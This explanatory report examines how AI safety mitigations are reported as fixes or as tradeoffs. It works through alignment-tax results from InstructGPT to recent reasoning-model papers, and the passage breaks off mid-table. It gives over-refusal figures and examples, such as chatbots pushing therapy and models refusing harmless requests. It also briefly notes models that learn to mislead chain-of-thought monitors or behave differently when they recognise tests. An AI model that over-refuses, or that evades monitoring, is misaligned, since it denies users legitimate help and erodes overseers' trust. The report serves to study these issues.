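# Reporting AI safety measures as tradeoffs or as solutions

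## What it means to report a safety measure as a fix or as a tradeoff

In AI safety, a mitigation is a change to an AI model, or to the system around it, meant to make a harmful behaviour rarer. For example, a company might train a chatbot to refuse requests for weapons instructions, block suspicious messages before they reach it, or keep dangerous material out of the text the model learns from. Researchers and companies can truthfully report the same mitigation as a fix or as a tradeoff. They present it as a fix if they report only that the harmful behaviour was common and is now rare, and as a tradeoff if they also report what the change made worse and how much of the problem remains.

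*SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, to check each request for malicious intent. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of harmful requests handled safely rose from 52% to 99%. Reporting only that rise would present the training as a fix. A report of the tradeoff would also include the increase in refusals of harmless requests, from 5% to 48%, and the small drop in the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, from 65.5 to 64.8. The harmless requests came from test sets full of questions that merely sound dangerous, so the 48% does not carry over to everyday use. A variant with extra training against needless refusals refused 22% of the harmless requests and handled 96% of the harmful ones safely.

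The paper's abstract describes "effectively eliminating the safety tax". This is nearly right, because Sun and colleagues count only lost reasoning ability as the tax. The abstract also mentions "significantly lower over-refusal rates". The rates are lower than those of most rival methods, but both versions refused needlessly more often than the original model did.

Developers use reports on safety measures to decide whether to release a model, funders use them to choose which research to back, and regulators use them to judge whether safeguards suffice. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that developers and regulators can base deployment decisions on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces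 a worked example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. If a safety case shows only that one measurement fell, decision-makers cannot tell what users lost or whether another option would have had smaller drawbacks.

### Training, refusals and the alignment tax

Developers build a language model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *Safety Tax*, for example, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements instead of ready-made answers. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model often learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that score well. These ratings measure approval,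 which is only a stand-in for what is good for people. Bengio and colleagues note that one known result is models that flatter the user.

A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks and a score. Capability benchmarks use tasks such as exam questions and programming problems. Safety benchmarks often use harmful requests, and a judge, now usually another AI model, decides whether each answer was harmful. A model's harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it complies with. The opposite error, refusing a harmless request, is called a false refusal or over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example in which Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to help a user with a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech.

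It is tempting to count refusals and call the result safety. But a model can answer a harmful request in a harmless way, by changing the subject or giving a warning, and then the two counts part. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) follows several models through five rounds of fine-tuning. For the smallest, with one billion parameters, harmful answers often became rarer while compliance went up. Judged by refusals, that model was getting worse, and judged by the content of its answers it was getting better. (Small models also write less coherently, which may have confused the judges.)

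The alignment tax is what a mitigation costs in capability, money, time or usefulness, compared with the same system without it. The term goes back to 2021. Papers usually measure a narrower quantity, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes as a subtraction:

tax = score on a general evaluation before safety training − score after it

If a model scores 80 before safety training and 78 after, the alignment tax is 2 points. The tax is negative if the training raises the score. Huang and colleagues use "safety tax" for the alignment tax on reasoning ability when developers train a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Sun and colleagues set the safety tax to zero whenever the reasoning score does not fall, no matter how many harmless requests the model now refuses. None of these definitions is wrong, but a paper's method can remove the tax under one and leave a large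 tax under another.

### Four invented models

Suppose a developer has four versions of one model and gives each the same harmful requests and the same capability benchmark.

| Model | Harmful requests complied with | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| A (no mitigation) | 40% | 80 |
| B | 10% | 78 |
| C | 12% | 75 |
| D | 2% | 70 |

B complies with fewer harmful requests than C and also scores higher, so anyone who cares only about these two numbers will prefer B. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so B dominates C. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. Here it contains A, B and D. A has the highest score and D the lowest compliance, and a developer who wants to improve on B in either column has to accept a worse number in the other.

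An announcement that "D cuts harmful compliance by 95%" would be true, since D removes 38 of the original 40 percentage points. But it would omit the loss of 10 benchmark points and the fact that B already achieves a 75% cut while losing only 2. Going from A to B removes 30 percentage points of harmful compliance and loses 2 benchmark points, a ratio of 15 to 1. Going from B to D removes another 8 and loses another 8, a ratio of 1 to 1. Reporting only the total change from A to D, 38 points for 10, would hide how much worse the tradeoff becomes after B. An announcement of C could report a 70% cut, which would sound fine to readers who had not seen B's results.

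A poor ratio between the two columns is not in itself a reason to reject D, because the columns have no common unit. The last 8 points may matter more than the first 30 if the harmful requests are about making a pathogen, but probably not if they are about rude jokes. People other than the developer can make that judgement if they have the full table.

The frontier also depends on which measures the table includes. If it also included false refusals, and B refused 15% of harmless requests and C only 3%, C would be back on the frontier, because no other model would match it on all three measures. Similarly, in the results of Sun and colleagues, the reasoning measure hardly changes but the refusal measure changes a great deal.

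Published models scatter in much the same way. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both measures, at 0.8% and 0.16%, so it dominates Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-R1-7B almost never refused a harmless request (0.26%) but complied with 29.7% of harmful ones. Airavata did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. Across all 21 models the two rates were practically uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so models that refused more harmless requests did not tend to comply with fewer harmful ones. The study's two AI judges agreed well about needless refusals but much less about what counted as harmful, so the gap between Llama and Qwen in needless refusals (11.1% versus 0.8%) is solid, but their gap in harmful compliance (0.3% versus 0.16%)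 may not be.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a much tighter link for agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions. Across all the training set-ups, greater safety went with less helpfulness (R² = 0.77, meaning that one score accounts for 77% of the variation in the other). Training for both at once only produced another point on the same line, even though the training data contained answers that scored high on both. This conflicts less than it seems to with a comparison of finished models from many developers, which shows that some models combine the two better than others. Varying the training within one study shows what those particular methods can achieve, so a developer may well face a tradeoff that another developer has already improved on.

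Researchers should not assume a tradeoff by default either; they need evidence for one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, from the training data and then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated capabilities. In the invented table, such a model would still score 80 but have far less harmful knowledge than A. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that evaluators should report capability, robustness of behaviour and governance disclosure separately instead of combining them into a single safety score.

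O'Brien and colleagues also state their residual risk, the harm that may still occur after a mitigation is in place. A filtered model has not learned the dangerous facts, but it can use them if someone supplies them in the prompt or through a search tool. The paper's abstract includes this limitation alongside the positive results.

### Four questions to ask of a mitigation

For each of the cases from 2021 onwards, we can say what downsides the mitigation had, in which situations it was tested, whether it lasted under later tests or further training, and whether it made the problem harder to measure. These answers are often not in the paper or announcement that introduced the mitigation.

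An average score can hide a large loss of ability on one task. The 7-billion-parameter model of Sun and colleagues lost less than a point on average across five benchmarks, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, dropped from 39.8 to 33.7, while the other four held or rose. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a starker pattern. After one round of preference training, a model kept its skill at extracting information, lost 3.5 points on a task with structured output, and collapsed on a routing task. Testing only extraction would have shown no alignment tax. The paper covers just three tasks and does not establish the cause.

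Some downsides of safety measures never appear on capability benchmarks. *ManagerBench* (2025) makes models choose between achieving an operational goal and avoiding harm to people, and finds that some leading models of 2025 avoided harm at "a steep cost to their pragmatism". An honest table of results therefore needs several columns. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) lists general usefulness, harmful behaviour and willingness to answer harmless requests side by side, and reports a large gain in safety with small losses in usefulness and willingness to answer.

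A finding of "no measurable cost" also depends on how precise the measurement was. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart with confidence. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A half-point rise or fall in a score often means very little.

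A static test uses a fixed set of harmful inputs, while an adaptive test lets the tester adjust the inputs to the defence. The difference matters because attackers adapt. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues list several, such as requests in Morse code, requests in languages that are rare in the training data, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking pieces. Many current models resist most of these, but people keep finding new ones. A model can therefore pass a test built from last year's jailbreaks and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

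A held-out evaluation tests a model in situations that differ from those the mitigation was trained on, and the difference can be small or large. Huang and colleagues tested their models on harmful questions that were not in the training data, but the questions in one of their two training sets came from the same family of data as the test. Doing well on new questions of a familiar kind shows that a model has done more than memorise, but it does not show how the model will behave in a long conversation or as an agent with access to somebody's email.

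Whether a mitigation lasts depends partly on what happens to the model afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues write that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods for making open-weight models resistant to tampering. In their experiments, even training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. Their filtered models withstood the same training, as well as 10,000 steps of deliberate training on biological-threat material. No defence they tried survived that kind of deliberate training when the prompt also contained the relevant passage. Whether a measure is found to last therefore depends on the attack, and that finding can change after publication. The measure's drawbacks can also become avoidable, since a later method may give the same protection with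 fewer of them.

Finally, a mitigation can hide the signs of a problem without fixing it. Developers can monitor a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out, for signs of misbehaviour. But if they train the model to write harmless-looking steps, Bengio and colleagues warn, it can learn to mislead, and the monitor stops being useful. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, causes a related difficulty. According to the same report, it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use. This affects how to read a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A lower failure rate may mean that the model behaves better in general, or only when it recognises a test. If model D in the table could recognise a test, its 2% would apply only to tests, and its behaviour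 with real users would still be unknown.

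## Early human-feedback training and the first measured alignment taxes

The term "alignment tax" is at least a year older than the first attempts to measure one. In *Current work in AI alignment*, an April talk, Christiano (2020) discussed how to reduce the disadvantage of insisting on AI systems that try to do what people want. *Alignment tax*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, credits Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses: paying the tax, for instance by persuading developers to accept it, and reducing it by working on algorithms that are easier to align. The underlying worry is older than the term. The entry's reading list includes a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (AGI is artificial general intelligence).

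*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the tax as a difference between test scores. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, started with about the mildest intervention possible. They wrote fourteen imaginary conversations with an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate, and placed them before each task they gave the model. This 4,600-word prompt did not change the model itself, so they could run each test with and without it and compare the scores.

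They tried this on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the two largest did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but changing the formatting of the questions moved scores far more.

According to the abstract, such interventions "do not compromise the performance of large models". This fits the programming results but slightly overstates the Lambada results. Askell and colleagues also warned that their result did not mean "more intensive alignment interventions will incur no cost". Three months later, OpenAI published results from a much more intensive intervention.

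### InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, continued text and did not reliably follow instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced a list of other story assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to change this with help from about 40 contractors.

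The training had three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Third, the researchers used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts. In slightly simplified notation, the third step maximises

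objective(φ) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E′[ log π(t) ]

Here φ denotes the model's parameters, which training adjusts. In the first part, x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and E is the average over many such pairs. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the supervised model from the first step. The logarithm of their ratio grows as the model drifts towards answers that the supervised model would rarely have written. β sets the size of the penalty for this drift. Without such a penalty, a model tends to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

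The second part deals with the alignment tax. In it, t is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data, E′ is the average over such pieces, and log π(t) is higher the better the model still predicts that text. γ sets the weight of this part, and setting it to 0 gives plain RLHF. The researchers found that a value of 27.8 worked well at every model size. InstructGPT normally refers to the version trained with this part included.

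The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contains no worked examples. Higher is better in every row, but the rows use different scales.

| Test | GPT-3 | Plain RLHF | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading passages and reasoning about numbers) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
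| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Plain RLHF lowered all four scores, three of them by 14 points or more. Mixing in the original text raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It also recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, though both stayed more than 4 points below GPT-3. On DROP it recovered only about 2 of the 14 lost points. Plain RLHF raised some other scores, such as the score on a test of judging whether a film review is positive, which rose from 89.8 to 92.0.

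The DROP result looks less alarming when the prompt includes a few worked examples. GPT-3 scored 35.3, plain RLHF 27.8 and the mixed version 33.3. Much of the loss without examples was therefore probably due to failure to give the kind of answer the test required, which the examples could show, and less of it to weaker reading ability. Reinforcement learning cannot be the whole cause, because a model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8 without examples and 35.9 with them.

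Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, raising β to keep the model closer to its starting point. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even 100 times the usual value did not restore the scores, and the reward fell a lot.

The mixing doubled the time the reinforcement learning took and reversed some of the gain in truthfulness. The total computation was still small, at 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time, the plain RLHF model 75% and the mixed one 69%. For the smallest model the three figures were 19%, 52% and 29%, so the mixing removed most of the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues' statement that the mixing did not compromise the contractors' preference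 scores was still accurate, because truthfulness was measured separately.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the regressions differently in different parts of the paper. In the abstract, they report "minimal performance regressions on public NLP datasets" (NLP is natural language processing). In the results section, they name DROP, SQuADv2 and translation as tests on which InstructGPT still lagged, and call for more work on them. In the discussion, they call RLHF a "low-tax alignment technique". "Minimal" is a poor description of a score that fell from 27.5 to 15.2, though I would not call this concealment, since the full scores are in an appendix and the term "alignment tax" appears in the introduction. They had reason to care about the difference, because they feared that a high tax would tempt people to use models that were more capable but less aligned.

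Despite this alignment tax, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and on tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information about half as often (21% versus 41%). The training put helpfulness to the user first and did not produce a model that refused harmful requests. For example, InstructGPT gave tips on shoplifting when someone asked for them.

### A tax for small models and a bonus for large ones

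A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported nearly the opposite result. The Anthropic researchers trained models of seven sizes, again up to 52 billion parameters, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They averaged each model's accuracy over seven tests, mostly multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense. RLHF lowered the small models' accuracy, which the researchers called a "severe" tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. The researchers called this an alignment bonus. They wrote that the answer to whether alignment training compromises capabilities was "an almost-categorical no" for large models.

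There were a few exceptions. The larger models did not improve on TriviaQA, a quiz without answer options. RLHF raised the programming score of a large code model, but giving the original model a good prompt raised it slightly more. The people who supplied the feedback had mostly talked to 52-billion-parameter models, so the smaller models learned from conversations unlike their own. Some of their alignment tax may come from that mismatch rather than from their size.

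The choice of tests probably explains much of why InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, showed an alignment tax when Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model did not. Size cannot explain the difference. InstructGPT lost most on reading comprehension and translation, where the model has to write out its answer, and Anthropic's tests included neither. But both papers used HellaSwag, and plain RLHF lowered OpenAI's score on it and raised Anthropic's. The two companies also trained their models differently, so the results do not isolate a single cause.

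Bai and colleagues did find a tradeoff outside the capability tests. A reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless answer, and one trained only on harmlessness did equally badly on helpfulness. Earlier in the project, many of their chatbots recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This over-caution is close to false refusal, and multiple-choice exams would not detect it.

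The researchers traced the behaviour to how they had collected the data. A model can score very well on hostile prompts by replying that it can't answer, which is easier to learn than being useful. They had also asked contractors in the hostile conversations to pick the *more harmful* of two answers, to explore the models' weaknesses. The data therefore showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a good reply, such as one explaining why the request is harmful. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed the behaviour.

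The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was also smaller in larger models. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training the reward model, accuracy on helpfulness dropped by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. The conflict was real, but its size depended on the model and the data, both of which could improve.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) added a larger-scale comparison, of GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams, and OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pre-training. RLHF did make the model's calibration clearly worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy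 before RLHF but not afterwards. This is a loss for users who need to know when to double-check an answer, though not for those who only want the right letter.

The exam result also does not answer the question InstructGPT had raised. GPT-4's published DROP score of 80.9 was measured before RLHF, and the report's main benchmark table does not include a DROP score for the model people used.

### Trading reward against reading and translation

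*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked the alignment tax during training. The researchers used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. As the reward rose from round to round, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling. Common-sense scores first rose and then fell, so a researcher who had tested only common sense and stopped early would have reported a gain.

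Lin and colleagues treat the tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. They compared many known remedies, including stopping training early, penalising changes to the model's weights, and training only a small set of added weights. Each remedy preserved more of the old skills at the loss of some reward. In terms of the invented table in the previous section, most of them moved the model along a frontier without improving the frontier.

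The best remedy was also about the simplest. Take the weights of the model before RLHF, θ₀, and after it, θ, and average them:

averaged weights = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

At α = 0 the averaged model is the old model, and at α = 1 it is the new one. A developer can try many values of α without retraining. At almost any level of reward, averaging preserved more of the old model's skills than the other methods did. OpenAI's remedy of mixing in original training text did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much old text as new. Lin and colleagues suggest that such a sample is still a tiny part of the original training data and so misses many skills.

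Averaging two sets of weights can, surprisingly, give a better compromise than either model alone. The researchers' explanation is that the two models have learned partly different features, meaning patterns they use to recognise things in text, and a mixture is less likely to fail because these features rarely all fail together. This helps only where both tasks can use the same features. The early layers of a language model are the best candidates because they handle basic matters such as word meanings, which both translation and polite conversation need. When the researchers averaged only the early layers, reward and old skills both improved. They had proved the underlying mathematical result only for a much simpler model, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the proof.

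They then let the early, middle and late layers each have their own α, and chose the three values to maximise reward while holding their average fixed. The paper shows most of its results as curves, but it gives exact scores for two public 7-billion-parameter chat models. "Win rate" is the share of a model's answers that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred to a reference model's.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
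|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| the same, averaged | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| the same, averaged | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

In both cases the averaged model dominates the original. The gains are small, though, and the table has no error margins, so I read the result as a modest recovery of old skills with no visible loss in preference. The table also omits the scores from before preference training, so it does not show how much of the tax was left. Lin and colleagues state in their limitations that the tax "has not been fully eliminated". All their models were smaller than the size at which Bai and colleagues saw the tax disappear, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

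### Can the tax be negative?

If RLHF makes a model more useful, its alignment tax is arguably negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay from September 2024, makes this argument with RLHF as its main example. AI companies are under enormous commercial pressure to build more capable systems. If a safety method has no alignment tax, they have no reason to skip it, and if it also improves the product, even companies with no interest in safety have a reason to adopt it. According to the essay, this has already happened once, with RLHF, which makes models less toxic and which every leading lab uses, probably because customers prefer the result.

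In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues estimated that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what their customers used the models for, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Most customers would have gained a lot from InstructGPT and never noticed its lower DROP score, but a company that used GPT-3 to translate French documents might have noticed worse translations.

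The size of the bonus also depends on what RLHF is compared with. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. In Bai and colleagues' programming test, a prompt alone slightly outperformed RLHF. Some of the apparent gain in capability therefore comes from making better use of abilities the model already had.

A commenter on the essay raised a harder objection. RLHF usually trains for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the gain in usefulness may come entirely from the helpfulness training. If raters had ignored harm, the model might have become even more useful, in which case harmlessness training does have a positive tax. The authors replied that the commenter was underrating how much RLHF changes a model beyond its refusals. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. The right comparison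 is with the same model without harmlessness training, and Bai and colleagues came close to it when they trained some models for helpfulness alone. Those models were far easier to talk into harmful behaviour, while the models with both kinds of training were still very helpful. This suggests that the tax on harmlessness was low for large models by 2022, which is good news, but it doesn't show that the tax was negative.

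Another commenter pointed out that even if a method improves today's products, a safe version of a much more powerful future system may still be harder to build than a dangerous one. This difficulty is closer to the cost that concerned Christiano and Yudkowsky, and no benchmark score from 2022 measures it. The authors conceded that the two issues are different.

Later researchers have still found the tax to be uneven across skills, and have mostly given up on a single figure for it. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* describes a model that kept one skill intact and lost another almost completely, which repeats the pattern of the InstructGPT table on a smaller scale. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* shares Lin and colleagues' view of the tax as forgetting, a problem that researchers had studied for decades before chatbots. Support for Bai and colleagues' suggestion that the tax fades as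 models grow has been more mixed. Since 2025, researchers have measured a new safety tax on reasoning models, and some have proposed a geometric theory of when a tax is avoidable.

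## Safety training of reasoning models and claims that its cost can be removed

Reasoning models revived research on the alignment tax in 2025. A developer can make one by training an ordinary chat model on worked solutions that include long chains of thought. The model then solves much harder problems, but it often becomes more likely to answer harmful questions, so the developer adds a round of safety training. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of each stage, including the safety tax from the safety training.

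Their main model was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made from the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct. They safety-trained it with two datasets, each containing 1,000 harmful questions. In DirectRefusal, which they created, every question comes with the same one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. In SafeChain, an earlier dataset, the refusal follows a long chain of thought about the particular request.

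The reasoning column below is the average accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), MATH500 (also mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received an answer a moderation model judged harmful.

| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
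| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, lowering their rate by 59.6 points. It also lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than before any reasoning training. SafeChain had smaller effects, lowering the rate of harmful answers by 29.6 points and accuracy by 7.1. Both methods took negligible computing time on eight GPUs, 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain.

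Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more 32-billion-parameter models, testing reasoning only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 15 points in both. With SafeChain, one model lost 1 point and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other, LIMO32B, lost 8 points and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so SafeChain did not trade accuracy for safety in that model.

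They concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off", but only for this order of training. They also cautioned that reinforcement learning might behave differently from the supervised fine-tuning they used. A survey from later that year, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), omits this caution and defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. By then, one team had reported safety training with almost no loss.

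Huang and colleagues also did not measure false refusals. To illustrate the effect of training, they asked the models for the F-word in Spanish and counted this as a harmful question. The original model worked out the answer at length, the SafeChain model wrongly concluded that there was no such word, and the DirectRefusal model refused. Many users would call that a false refusal.

### Four ways to shrink the tax

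One explanation for the tax is that the safety data reads very differently from the model's own output. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), a team that included *Safety Tax*'s lead author, tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rewrite the chains of thought and refusals in the training data in its own words. If a rewrite exceeded a length limit or commented on the task, they kept the original. They then fine-tuned the model as usual.

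Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut this to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten version cut it only to 48.7%. For a second dataset, R1-ACT, the average was 21.1% after ordinary training and 42.3% after training on the rewritten version. The abstract highlights these gains of 30.2 and 21.2 points over ordinary safety training, but omits the 3.4-point gain on a third dataset, STAR-1. Even with rewriting, the model still scored between 9 and 16 points lower than before safety training, so the abstract's verb, "mitigates", is accurate.

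Rewriting also made the model slightly less safe. With DirectRefusal, the share of safe answers to a set of jailbreaks fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. A side result that may matter more in practice is that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful questions, and reasoning got worse as Xie and colleagues added more unrewritten data. Part of the reasoning loss in such experiments may come from using far more safety data than the model needs.

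A different approach is to keep the data and limit how training can change the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

new weights = W + (a/r) B A

Here B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and a is a scaling constant. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, ordinary training adjusts 70 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 1 adjusts 19,000.

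*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives a reason to expect this to work. Earlier research had found that one or a few directions inside a model largely govern whether it refuses. But in the paper's experiments, training a whole model on DirectRefusal changed most layers along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. Most of that change was presumably unnecessary for refusing and could interfere with reasoning.

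The paper tests LoRA on reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and programming tasks. The adapted models were about as safe as fully trained ones and reasoned about as well as the originals. Rank 1 was enough, and adapting only the middle 16 of the 48 layers often worked nearly as well as adapting them all. The 14-billion model got slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion model slightly worse on AIME, while the 7-billion model improved. The abstract describes LoRA as a way to "largely bypass" the tradeoff, which fits these results, but the title and a section heading leave out "largely".

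Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks as out of scope, so "safe" here means safe against plainly worded harmful requests. They also proved, for a simple linear model, that the damage LoRA does to an old skill is roughly proportional to

(rank used − rank needed) / (number of directions the old skill depends on)

LoRA should therefore harm a complex skill such as reasoning less than a simple one. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model without reasoning training, LoRA indeed no longer gave a good compromise between safety and usefulness. But this model was also much smaller than the others, so its size may have caused the failure.

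LoRA limits the number of directions that training can change but does not choose them to avoid particular skills. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, did choose them. They ran 1,000 ordinary examples of common sense, mathematics and code through a model and recorded the inputs that reached each layer, as the columns of a matrix K. They then allowed only those changes Δ to the weights for which ΔK = 0. The layer's output on the recorded inputs then stays the same:

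(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

In practice almost no direction is completely unused, so they treated a direction as free if the recorded inputs barely used it. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers other inputs only to the extent that they resemble the recorded ones.

Niu and colleagues tested two chat models, neither of them a reasoning model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, two collections of such requests, and none of seven capability scores fell by more than 0.1 points. Llama3-8B-Instruct also became much safer, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 96.2 to 93.2. That drop makes the abstract's phrase "without sacrificing accuracy on general tasks" too strong, since the abstract lists instruction-following among those tasks. The underlying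 tradeoff also remained, because recording a larger number of ordinary examples preserved more general ability but made the models less safe.

Sun and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model opened this report, used a less strict rule within reinforcement learning. Another AI model graded each answer to a harmful request on four points: whether the chain of thought recognised the malicious intent, whether everything the model wrote was harmless, whether the answer matched the reasoning, and whether it offered something useful instead. At every training step they computed two directions of change, s for better safety and r for better reasoning. If the two conflicted (s · r < 0), they removed the conflicting part of s:

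corrected s = s − ((s · r) / |r|²) r

For example, if r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 2), the safety step would make reasoning worse, and the corrected step is (0, 2). If s = (1, 2), the step needs no correction. They proved that this method removes the damage to reasoning for very small steps. For the larger steps used in practice, they proved only an upper limit on the damage.

The 7-billion model's average capability score fell slightly, while the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models gained 1.5 and 0.5 points. However, Sun and colleagues trained the models on mathematics and programming problems alongside safety, and this practice could have made up for a loss from the safety training. To rule this out, they would need to compare each model with one that had the same practice but no safety training, and their main results include no such model. The correction seems to help capability modestly. Without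 it, the 7-billion model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on MATH500 and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, the one test where its score fell after training.

| Paper | Models (billions of parameters) | Wording in the abstract | False refusals in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
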